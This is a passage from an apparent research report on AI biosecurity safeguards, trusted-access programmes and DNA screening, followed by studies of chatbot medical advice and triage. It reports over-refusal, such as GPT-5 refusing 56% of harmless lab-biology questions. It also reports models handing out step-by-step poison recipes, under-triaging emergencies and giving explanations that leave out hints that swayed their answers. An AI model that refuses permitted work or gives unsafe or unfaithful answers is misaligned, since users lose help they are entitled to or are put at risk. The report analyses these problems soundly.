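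Anthropic has widened its restrictions as its models have improved. Anthropic (2025) described the protections on Claude Opus 4 as narrowly focused on certain tasks. Claude Fable 5 now passes "most requests related to biology and chemistry" to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. But *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) says that Fable 5 rejects dual-use biology questions entirely. The Irish Times and Leong may be describing different kinds of request.

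A user whose request goes to an older model still gets an answer. If this were a tenth as bad for the user as a refusal, the developer could wrongly flag ten times as many requests with the same total harm to users. But an attacker would also get the older model's help.

Few measurements exist of how often models refuse harmless questions. *A data brief on frontier LLMs and biosafety* reports that, in its test, GPT-5 refused every dual-use request but also 56% of harmless questions about laboratory biology. It also reports that Mistral Medium 3.1, from the French developer Mistral, helped with all the harmless questions but also with many of the sensitive ones. Refusing 56% of harmless questions would make a model nearly useless for laboratory work, but the figure is a poor guide to current models because it describes a model from August 2025 and such rates depend heavily on which questions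 the testers choose.

No comparable figure appears to exist for medical questions about toxicology or overdose, where over-refusal could be more dangerous. A parent whose child has swallowed tablets may ask the same question as a poisoner. Suppose that for every poisoner who asks, 1,000 people ask because of an emergency. If an answer raised the poisoner's chance of killing someone by 1 percentage point, and a refusal raised each patient's risk of death by 0.01 percentage points, refusing everyone would prevent 0.01 deaths on average and cause 0.1. These numbers are also invented, but a strict filter is much harder to justify when wrongly answering and wrongly refusing can each kill someone and neither can start a pandemic. A model can often avoid this trade-off by telling the user to call a poison centre or an ambulance, which helps the parent but not the poisoner.

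Digital Trends reports that OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to let models refuse large numbers of biology questions because public-health workers and drug researchers rely on the models. But according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, some users who asked for these recipes got step-by-step guides that OpenAI's employees said high school students could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts.

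Anthropic's response to over-refusal is to give scientists separate access. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that the sciences would need trusted access programmes. Kevin Esvelt, the biologist whose test of Claude is described earlier, has consulted for both companies and takes a similar view. He told reporters that the industry should withhold more biological information and share it only with approved users, according to The Star.

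### Trusted access

Under trusted access, a developer checks who a user is and then gives them a model with fewer restrictions. This can spare many honest users from being wrongly flagged without loosening the filter for everyone else. If 60% of the legitimate requests in the first example came from vetted users, and the developer switched off the filter for them, wrong flags would fall from 10,000 to 4,000. If one of the ten malicious requests also came from a vetted user, the number caught would fall from 9.9 to 8.9. The exchange looks favourable, although the attacker who passed the vetting would probably be a trained scientist, who could do more with the model than most attackers.

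OpenAI's main programme for defensive work is Rosalind Biodefense, which gives approved developers free use of GPT-Rosalind, its model for the life sciences. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists the kinds of work the programme supports, including early detection of outbreaks, models of how diseases spread, and screening. Qualified applicants can be from any country. In *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, OpenAI asks them to explain how their project would make society more resilient. OpenAI has separately given selected US government bodies and allied partners access.

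The first partners include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which is studying how AI can help scientists find promising medical treatments, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which wants to speed up vaccine development. OpenAI's announcement describes these organisations' plans but gives no measured results, so there is no evidence yet that the programme has improved anyone's defences.

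Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic keeps protein design and other research biology out of general access in its most capable model, and has planned to open the full abilities of Mythos 5 to vetted users. Amodei suggests building on pharmaceutical companies' existing protocols for handling dangerous materials. Anthropic would then not have to invent its own system, but this approach would favour large companies over a small university laboratory that might need the model just as much.

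RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) cites human genome data as a precedent for controlled access. Researchers can apply to use such data under rules that protect privacy. This suggests that a similar system could be practical for biology models, but one mistaken approval could do far more damage than a leak of genome data, which harms people's privacy.

Vetting can establish that someone works at a real institution, but it reveals much less about their intentions. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who would presumably have passed any credential check. Developers therefore still need to monitor vetted users, though they can tolerate more unusual requests from them. Vetting also takes time, and researchers who first need a model during an outbreak may have little to spare. Approving public-health agencies in advance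 would solve much of that problem.

### Removing dangerous material from training data

Leaving dangerous material out of training data is most attractive for open-weight models, whose users can remove refusals. AISI's experiment with protein models, described in the previous section, is the best evidence that this can work.

Some developers of specialised biology models, which resemble chatbots in design but learn from DNA instead of text, have already done this. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), they left out virology data because they worried about releasing that ability. As with AISI's models, further training could undo this if the data is still online. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who helped write a framework for handling such data, wants legitimate researchers to have access to it but opposes posting the most sensitive data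 where anyone can get it anonymously.

Controlling access to the data would make the protection harder to undo but would hinder some research. Guerra told Axios that biological data is mostly open because biologists collect it to make discoveries and save lives. She proposes tiers of access that would reserve only the datasets easiest to misuse for legitimate scientists. Tiers would work best for new data, because data that many people have already copied would stay available.

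Leaving material out of training also affects everyone who uses the model, including the people best placed to use that material well. A developer can lift a filter for a vaccine researcher, but it can't easily restore knowledge the model never learned. The developer could train two versions, an open one without the sensitive material and a closed one with it for vetted users, but that would cost more, and the closed version would have to be protected from theft.

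### Screening orders for DNA

Someone with dangerous instructions still needs materials. For some kinds of attack, these may include synthetic DNA, which specialised companies make chemically and sell to laboratories. Synthetic DNA also has many good uses, and according to IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* (2026), it has helped put some patients' cancers into remission.

According to Big Think, suppliers first confirm who is ordering, and a known scientific institution is a good sign. They can then compare the requested sequence with a list of sequences of concern.

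Screening DNA orders works the same way whichever AI model the customer used, including an open-weight model with no safeguards. It also has a base-rate problem, since nearly all customers are honest, but a wrong flag is easier to correct than a wrong refusal. A supplier can call the customer and ask what the DNA is for, which nobody could do for 10,000 blocked chatbot requests in every million. A short delay also matters less for a delivery than for a conversation.

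The main technical weakness of screening is its reliance on fixed lists. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that such lists will not be enough once people can easily design new organisms, because a new design may not match anything on them. CSIS judged that this was well beyond the AI systems of the time but might be closer than it seemed. According to RAND's podcast, researchers have since used AI to design entirely new viruses, although these infect only bacteria. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of OpenAI's partners, is working on screening that checks what a sequence would do as well as what it resembles.

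The tests described earlier gave mixed evidence on whether current models can defeat screening. None of them showed what would happen with a real order, where the supplier would also check the customer.

Gaps in screening may be a more immediate problem than clever designs, since an attacker would look for the supplier with the weakest checks. A proposal from the Belfer Center would require companies to screen every order longer than 50 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA), verify their customers and report those who fail the checks. It would also create a central system to examine orders. But a national rule would not bind suppliers abroad, and screening would not stop someone who already had dangerous material or a state that could make its own DNA.

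### RAND's layered strategy

Each of these measures fails against some attackers, so RAND proposes using several together. In August, RAND (2026) set out nine measures that restrict, detect or deter an attack:

| Aim | Number of measures | What they involve |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict information and AI tools | 3 | Includes safeguards for open-source models and managed access to sensitive systems |
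| Restrict materials | 1 | Wider screening of products and customers |
| Detect misuse | 2 | Monitoring AI use in real time, and sharing warning signs between companies and governments |
| Deter attacks | 3 | Early warning, tracing an attack to its source, and rapid response to outbreaks |

The layers target different attackers. Restrictions are aimed mainly at people acting alone with little money. States can get around them, so RAND's approach relies more on convincing states that they would be caught, or would gain little because health services would contain the outbreak quickly. A vaccine programme can therefore count as deterrence. Such a programme would do less to deter people who don't care about being caught, though a quick response would still save lives.

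Sharing information could also ease the base-rate problem. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises RAND's argument that signs which look ambiguous to one company may form a clear pattern when combined. In the first example, the odds that a request is malicious are about 1 to 100,000 before the classifier flags it and 1 to 1,000 afterwards. If the same person then placed a DNA order of a kind 100 times as common among attackers as among other flagged users, the odds would rise to about 1 to 10, high enough for investigators to reasonably look into every case.

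In practice, the second sign would usually add less, because a vaccine researcher who asks about a dangerous virus is also likely to order some of its DNA. Companies would also have to share information about customers who had done nothing wrong. RAND says its strategy needs legal clarification and a shared system that no company, agency or country can build alone.

Other work supports the general idea of layered protection. *A Biosecurity Agent* (2025) cites tests and audits that consistently found single layers of model protection insufficient. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) recommends a similar mix, including removing information from models, monitoring for outbreaks, and checking audit logs before DNA synthesis. However, RAND built its strategy by analysing what different attackers could do at each step, which is a sensible way to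 find gaps but cannot establish how much the nine measures would reduce the risk.

Several of the measures would be ineffective if the United States acted alone. RAND expects some of them to take years to build and argues for starting before the danger is undeniable. That argument is strongest for measures such as outbreak detection and rapid response, because they would also help against natural diseases and so would be worth much of their cost even if no one ever used AI in an attack.

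### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

The British government is funding this kind of defence. On 24 October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced an independent non-profit that will use frontier models to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. It will work with public bodies such as the UK Health Security Agency, and with the medicines regulator on rules for AI-designed drugs.

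| Contributor | What it will provide |
|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million in funding |
| OpenAI | £100 million in computing and model credits, plus trusted access through Rosalind Biodefense |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | Research collaboration, and possibly trusted access to Gemini and scientific models |
| Basecamp Research, a UK life sciences company | Access to its biology models, and technical expertise |

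Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the companies' share of the £300 million headline figure is not cash. The figure therefore overstates the lab's budget. The companies' credits can't pay for laboratory staff or equipment, and they probably cost OpenAI and Anthropic less than their stated value, since each company sets the price of its own models. The credits are still useful if the lab would otherwise have bought the same services. Trusted access may be worth more than the credits because money alone might not buy it.

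If the lab depends on these gifts, it could find it awkward to choose a rival's model or criticise a donor. The risk is smaller than it would be for an evaluator, because the lab's stated mission is to build defences and AISI will continue to test models. Stan reports that AISI will receive £120 million from the same package of more than £600 million for AI security.

The lab has no results yet, and the announcement did not give a director, site or start date, or say how long the £100 million must last. The lab could be a good test of trusted access if it published how quickly its scientists got approval, how often filters still blocked them, and whether they worked faster than similar teams using ordinary models. Developers have published little of this about their own programmes.

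## How accurate and safe is medical advice in tests without patients?

For most people who ask a chatbot about their health, the main danger is a wrong answer. The cheapest way to check for wrong answers is to ask a model medical questions and have doctors or another model grade the replies. These tests don't measure what a patient would do with the advice. Models from 2025 got about nine in ten exam questions right, and newer ones outscore physicians on OpenAI's own benchmarks. Independent testers have found worse results on emergencies, though researchers disagree about how much of that is due to how the testers asked the questions.

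### From exams to conversations

Early medical benchmarks relied heavily on questions like those in licensing exams. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2025 on 100 questions in the style of the US licensing exam. ChatGPT-5 got 92% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 89% and Claude Opus 4.1 86%.

An exam question describes the patient at length, includes every fact the candidate needs and has one right answer. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such questions with what people type into search engines, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" A doctor would need to ask several questions before answering that one, and an exam doesn't test whether a model would ask them.

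Misleading hints can also sharply lower exam scores. When Afolabi and colleagues added a line to exam questions naming a wrong option as the correct one, accuracy fell to 27% for ChatGPT, 17% for Claude and 15% for Gemini. The hint almost never appeared in ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations of their answers. Patients also give hints, for instance by writing that they are sure it's only heartburn. These hints are less blunt than those in the experiment, so their effect may be smaller.

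### How a rubric works

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, tests conversations instead. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that it contains 5,000 realistic conversations, which OpenAI produced partly with AI and partly by having people try to trip models up. Each conversation ends with a message that the model must answer. Physicians write a rubric for each one, listing what a good answer would include and what it should avoid. TechRound puts the total at 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. Meeting a criterion earns up to 10 points, and harmful advice costs points. Then

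score = (points earned − penalties) ÷ most points available.

Suppose a user writes to two models, "One of my calves has been swollen and sore since a long flight, and I've felt a little breathless today." These can be signs of a blood clot that has reached the lungs. One model replies with four friendly, well-organised paragraphs about why legs swell on planes. The other replies, "You may have a blood clot in your lung. Call an ambulance now."

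| What the rubric rewards | Points available | Fluent answer | Blunt answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to get emergency care now | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Explains that the symptoms could mean a clot in the lung | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Uses plain language | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Explains common causes of swelling after a flight | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 5 (25%) | 18 (90%) |

The fluent answer is entirely true, but it loses three-quarters of the points because it leaves out the warning. If it also included advice to see a doctor in a week, and the rubric had a 4-point penalty for suggesting delay, its score would fall to 5%.

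OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model grades each answer against the criteria. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. That is probably good enough for an average over thousands of conversations, but one mistake can greatly change the score for a single conversation. In the example, misjudging the first criterion would change the score by half the available points.

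Draelos and colleagues raise the more fundamental objection that HealthBench penalises unsafe advice only if a physician thought to include it in that rubric, and no rubric can list every kind of bad advice. If the fluent answer had recommended a firm massage of the calf, which could dislodge a clot, it would have lost no points unless the rubric mentioned massage. Rubrics are therefore better at detecting missing advice than unexpected mistakes.

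### What current models score

The latest version, HealthBench Professional, covers clinicians' work, including consultations, documentation and medical research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians scored 43.7 with unlimited time and web access. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 in its ordinary form and 59.0 in a version of ChatGPT built for clinicians.

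A short reply can miss many criteria even if every word is correct, so the physicians' score does not mean that more than half of what they wrote was wrong. This is presumably why OpenAI also reports scores adjusted for length. The examples were also selected partly for difficulty. About a third come from doctors who were trying to expose weaknesses in models, and OpenAI made the hardest conversations 3.5 times as common as they would otherwise have been.

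Models have improved since then, but their ranking depends on who runs the test. The AI software company Vellum lists the length-adjusted scores on HealthBench Professional at GPT-6 Astra's launch in September. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes its own index of health and medical tasks:

| Model | HealthBench Professional | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|
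| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 63.4 | 52 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 60.9 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 60.5 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 56.6 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | – | 61 |

GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 by about seven points on OpenAI's benchmark and trails it by six on the independent index. The two tests cover different tasks, so both results could be right. But a developer that writes a benchmark also decides what counts as a good answer, and may train its models to meet the same standard without showing them the questions.

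Omissions seem to be a bigger problem than false statements. In another Artificial Analysis test, which checks answers against a record, the highest accuracy score is 98.9%, but the highest completeness score is 64.8%.

In June, OpenAI also reported comparing models with doctors without using a rubric score. A panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses, some from models and some from other physicians who had the internet but no AI. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's responses higher than the physicians' and found that the model missed fewer warning signs and more often asked for information it needed. This is stronger evidence than a rubric score because the panel could object to anything in an answer. However, OpenAI ran the comparison and chose the conversations, and nobody outside the company appears to have repeated it.

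### What physicians found in 888 answers

The most detailed independent review of everyday health advice used models from 2024. Draelos and colleagues collected 222 primary care questions, split almost equally between internal medicine, children's health and women's health. They typed each question into four chatbots as a patient might, producing 888 answers. Fifteen physicians graded the answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them. They called an answer "problematic" if it fell below what a board-certified doctor in that specialty would write, and "unsafe" if acting on it could harm the patient.

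| Chatbot | Problematic answers | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | Between Claude's and GPT-4o's rates |
| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 (mostly version 3.1) | 43.2% | 13.1% |

The most common fault was failing to ask about something that would have changed the advice. In several answers, chatbots recommended giving water to babies without asking the child's age, though water can kill a young infant. Each chatbot, including the safest, left out important information in 18% to 22% of its answers.

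All four chatbots gave acceptable answers to 80 questions, and all four gave problematic answers to nine. For the other 133 questions (60% of the total), whether the answer was acceptable depended on the chatbot. Asking a second chatbot might therefore expose some mistakes, but a patient would still have to work out which answer was right.

Only one doctor marked the answers to each question, so a strict or careless marker could have affected the marks for all four answers. The study also had no doctors' answers for comparison. Draelos and colleagues expect doctors to give unsafe answers far less than 5% of the time, because doctors know their patients and can see their records. That is plausible, but OpenAI's panel found more faults in answers that doctors wrote to strangers than in GPT-5.5 Instant's answers.

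In a smaller study from the same period, *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), people wrote their own questions, and physicians judged about 76% of 212 answers to be valid. All the models in both studies are now obsolete. No independent study appears to have repeated the larger study with 2026 models, so the current rate of unsafe answers to everyday questions is unknown.

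### The ChatGPT Health triage test

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and under-triage means judging a case less urgent than it is. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health-focused version of its chatbot, in January 2026. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published a test of its triage within weeks.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT Health on 60 cases written by clinicians, covering 21 areas of medicine. Each case had 16 versions, which gave 960 responses. ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than was needed in 52% of the emergencies. In some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, or approaching respiratory failure, it advised getting checked within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital at once.

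ChatGPT Health also over-triaged 65% of the non-urgent cases but did well on cases of intermediate urgency, according to *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians. It got only 35% of non-urgent cases and 48% of emergencies right, though some summaries have reported these figures as error rates. The chatbot needed to be better at telling emergencies from non-urgent cases, because making it more cautious would send even more people with minor complaints to hospital.

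Lead author Ashwin Ramaswamy said in Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* that the chatbot handled textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions well, but struggled when the danger was not immediately apparent. It was also much more likely to give less urgent advice when someone played down the symptoms. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports an odds ratio of 11.7 for this shift. If 10% of recommendations had not been urgent enough without such remarks, that ratio would mean about 57% with them. The patient's race and gender made no significant difference.

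Critics argue that the test's format contributed to the failures. The chatbot could not ask questions and had to choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message, and give a numerical confidence score. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) describes two replications. One gave five frontier models 17 scenarios, both in this exam-style format and as messages a patient might write. The other followed the original method more closely. The critics also cite a finding that, in open-weight models, internal features linked to medicine were active while the model read the case but inactive when it picked a letter.

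The ban on questions is the most serious of these problems. When Pu and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health in August 2026, it asked the user for more information in 91% of its answers. The triage test therefore prevented something that at least the later version of the product nearly always does. But asking helps only if the user replies, and someone who has just read that they can wait two days may not reply.

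The format is unlikely to explain everything, since the chatbot recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions under the same rules. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (April 2026) also made models choose one of four levels, with much better results. The chatbots under-triaged only 23 emergencies in a study with at least 1,665 responses. If a quarter of those responses concerned emergencies, the under-triage rate for emergencies would be between 5% and 6%. Every message contained all the facts needed to choose the right level, which may have made the test easier.

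The 52% figure also rests on fewer cases than responses. Each case had 16 versions, so one misjudged emergency could produce up to 16 errors. The study is good evidence that ChatGPT Health missed some serious emergencies in early 2026, but poor evidence that it would miss half of those that real users describe. OpenAI has since replaced the underlying models with ones it claims are better at spotting emergencies. Repeating the test with patient-style messages and follow-up questions would test that claim.

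### Does the same question get the same answer?

Most tests ask each question once, but a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. Because Pu and colleagues had repeated every question in their audit of the chatbot and the API, they could also measure how much the answers had in common:

overlap = items in both answers ÷ items in either answer.

ChatGPT's answers each added an average of 6.7 items of medical content, such as possible diagnoses, tests and referrals. The overlap in these items between repeated answers from the same version was about 0.65, so two answers would typically share about five items and each include one or two that the other lacked. The web pages cited by GPT-5.4 varied much more. Each answer cited four or five pages, and the overlap was about 0.17, so two answers usually had only about one page in common.

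Variation is not necessarily a fault, because two good doctors would also mention different things. The audit did not assess whether the answers were correct. It matters more if the missing item is sometimes an urgent warning. Suppose a model leaves out a vital warning one time in 20. The chance that a test notices is

1 − 0.95ⁿ, where *n* is the number of times the tester asks.

The chance of seeing the omission is 5% in one attempt and 14% in three. A tester would need to ask the same question 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it, but a model with millions of users will make the omission regularly.

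In the audit, ChatGPT Health also did not activate for eight of the 50 questions, all eight of which were about someone other than the user. A parent asking about a sick child may therefore get the standard chatbot even after choosing the health version. This probably made little difference in the audit, since the medical content of the two versions' answers was almost indistinguishable, but it could matter more if OpenAI gives the health version better safeguards.

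### Doctors and lay readers

Like the novices in the laboratory trial, patients may not recognise a bad answer. Afolabi and colleagues tested this by having five physicians and ten people without medical training rate three models' answers to 30 questions from an online medical forum. The raters did not know which model had written each answer. The physicians clearly preferred ChatGPT-5, which they rated highest for accuracy, completeness and appropriate urgency, and lowest for potential harm. The lay readers gave all three models similarly good ratings for trustworthiness, clarity and usefulness.

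Lay readers tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. Training models on users' ratings could therefore make the advice worse even as its ratings improve. For Gemini, however, lay readers trusted the more accurate answers more.

The groups were small. The lay readers averaged about 25 years old, so they may not resemble the people who most need medical advice. They also answered different questions from the physicians, who rated accuracy directly. Still, the result is consistent with the Pew survey, in which nearly all users found chatbots' health information at least somewhat helpful.

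A model's confidence is also a poor guide. In the psychiatric test, the chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of their ratings, including those for all 23 missed emergencies. Models' explanations are unreliable too. When Afolabi and colleagues removed individual steps of a model's stated reasoning from the question, the answer changed only about 10% of the time, which suggests that many of those steps played little part in how the model reached its answer.

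### What an average conceals

A benchmark average gives a missed heart attack about the same weight as poor advice about a cold, unless its designers decide otherwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one health question in 100 describes an emergency, and that a wrong answer to it does 1,000 times as much harm as a wrong answer to a routine question:

| Model | Wrong on routine questions | Wrong on emergencies | Wrong overall | Harm per 100 questions |
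|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 5% | 20% | 70 |
| B | 10% | 30% | 10% | 310 |

Model B makes half as many mistakes but causes more than four times as much harm, so a developer that compared only overall error rates would choose the more harmful model.

Published safety figures also often leave out how serious the errors were. The Decoder reports that before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, doctors tested it in 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. That percentage doesn't show whether the other responses, about 28, contained only minor errors or whether several could have killed a patient.

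OpenAI also says that the share of health responses with a possible factual error fell by 71% in two months, but it did not publish the starting rate. If the share had fallen from 1% to 0.29%, a billion responses a week would still include 2.9 million with a possible error. Most would probably be harmless, but OpenAI's figure does not separate harmful errors from harmless ones.

Developers could fix much of this by reporting results for emergencies separately and publishing the worst answers along with the average. They would also need to test many more emergencies. Showing with 95% confidence that a model misses fewer than 1% of them would take about 300 different cases with no misses. The same report would have to include the rate of over-triage (advising more urgent care than needed), because a model that sent everyone to hospital would miss no emergencies.

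## What happens when patients and clinicians use the models?

People who ask a model for medical advice can make mistakes in what they tell it and in what they do with the reply. In a randomised trial at Oxford, models alone nearly always identified a relevant condition, but people who used those models did worse than people without them. Models have done better in clinics, where trained staff could correct them, though no study has yet shown that they improve patients' health.

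### The Oxford trial

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults. Each participant imagined having the symptoms described in one or two of ten scenarios, whose causes ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They then chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

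Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for every scenario. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the relevant conditions. Participants got credit if they named at least one condition on the list.

The team randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (a model that searches the web before answering), or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

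| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Significantly better than people using models | No significant difference from people using models |

The control group had higher odds of naming a relevant condition than the people using models, by a factor of 1.76. If a third of the people using models succeeded, about 47% of the control group did. The control group was also better at naming the more serious "red flag" conditions.

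Choosing the right level of care matters more to a patient than naming the condition, and the models made no statistically significant difference to how often people chose correctly. With 600 responses per group, the trial could have missed a real difference of five or six percentage points in either direction. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap between models alone and people using them. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that listed more would have had more chances to match the doctors' list. The scoring can't explain why the control group did better than the people using models, since the same rule applied to all participants.

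### Where the right answer got lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions and found that accuracy was lost both before and after the models gave their advice. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 91% to 99% when they received the whole scenario. People then named one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, so roughly half or more of the conversations with a correct suggestion did not lead to a correct answer.

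The first loss came partly from what people left out. Of the 30 transcripts the team read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, but in the other nine the user never did. A written test case avoids this problem because, as *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* points out, its writer has already done the mental work of triage.

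The models also made mistakes of their own. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In two other conversations, the model started with a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the user gave more details.

The second loss came from choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions people named in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying the AI "seemed pretty confident". Similarly, novices in the biology studies often scored lower with a model's help than the model did alone.

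### Would newer models do better?

All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated the trial with newer ones. Current models know more medicine, but lack of knowledge was not the main problem in the Oxford trial, so it could help more if models asked better questions. ChatGPT Health now nearly always asks for more information, which might reduce the first loss. The second loss would remain unless the model also made clear which possibility mattered most and what to do about it.

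There is some evidence that newer models still miss emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three made major safety errors and judged some cases less urgent than they were. No patients took part, so the study can't show whether people would have followed the advice.

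Simulated patients seem to be a poor substitute for real ones, though they would be a cheap way to test each new model. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time. Their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to how well real people named conditions, and only weakly related to how well real people chose the level of care.

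Sumant Ranji, a doctor who directs a diagnosis research centre at the University of California, San Francisco, commented on the trial in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* and advised patients not to use public models for diagnosis or triage at present. This advice is sensible for someone who can easily call a doctor or nurse, but less clearly right for someone who would otherwise use a search engine, because the trial found no significant difference in the level of care people chose.

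### A chatbot with a doctor watching

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a chatbot designed to interview patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between April and November 2025. Patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. It asked about their symptoms and history, then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor or nurse practitioner they were due to see. That clinician received a transcript and a summary of the chat.

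A different doctor watched every chat live through a shared screen. The supervisor had instructions to interrupt if anyone seemed at risk of harm, if the chat severely distressed the patient, if AMIE's messages could cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, the supervisor spoke with the patient and corrected any errors.

One hundred patients completed a chat, and the team analysed the 98 who also attended their appointment. No supervisor had to stop a chat. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, which describes the version published in *The Lancet*, reports that the researchers found one hallucination (a false statement by the model) and gave clinical clarifications in five cases. The earlier preprint reports only three remarks by supervisors. One corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come, and another explained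 when the patient should seek emergency care, help that a patient using a chatbot alone would not have had.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, and its first suggestion was right in 56%. These figures may slightly overstate its accuracy, because in 52 of the 98 cases no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, and the clinician who made it may have read AMIE's suggestions first. AMIE did somewhat better in those cases, though it still did well when a test had confirmed the diagnosis.

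Eight doctors compared AMIE's treatment plans with those of the patients' own clinicians. Neither the patients nor the clinicians had seen AMIE's plans. The eight doctors found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. Unlike AMIE, the clinicians had access to medical records and could physically examine the patients they saw in person.

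Clinicians who had read the transcript before the appointment found it helpful in 75% of cases. But a long list of possible diagnoses can alarm people. TechTarget reports that one patient seemed more anxious after AMIE mentioned lymphoma, a cancer, as one of them.

The patients were probably easier to advise safely than the general public, because clinic staff had already screened out emergencies and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. None of the 98 patients went on to emergency care, so the study can't show whether AMIE would recognise an emergency. Google's parent company funded the study, and many of the researchers work for Google.

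### How much can 98 patients show?

Finding no serious errors in 98 patients does not mean that the rate is zero. If a serious error happens in a share *p* of conversations, then

chance of seeing none in *n* conversations = (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving for it gives

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 98 patients, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/98), or about 3%, so the AMIE result is compatible with any rate from zero to about one serious error in 33 conversations. Dividing 3 by the number of patients gives approximately the same limit. By that approximation, researchers would need about 3,000 patients with no serious errors to rule out a rate above one in 1,000, and about 30,000 to rule out a rate above one in 10,000.

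If serious errors affected one in 1,000 patients, a study of 98 patients would have only a 9% chance of including even one. At that rate, the 40 million people who ask ChatGPT about healthcare on a given day would get 40,000 serious errors. ChatGPT's real rate could be higher or lower, since it is a different product with different users, but a study of 98 patients is too small to distinguish a safe system from one that would injure many people at that scale.

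The calculation also assumes that the supervisors would have noticed every serious error. If they missed half, zero stops in 98 chats would be compatible with a true serious-error rate of up to about 6%. Brodeur and colleagues fairly describe their work as a test of feasibility and call for larger trials.

### Helping clinicians in Kenya

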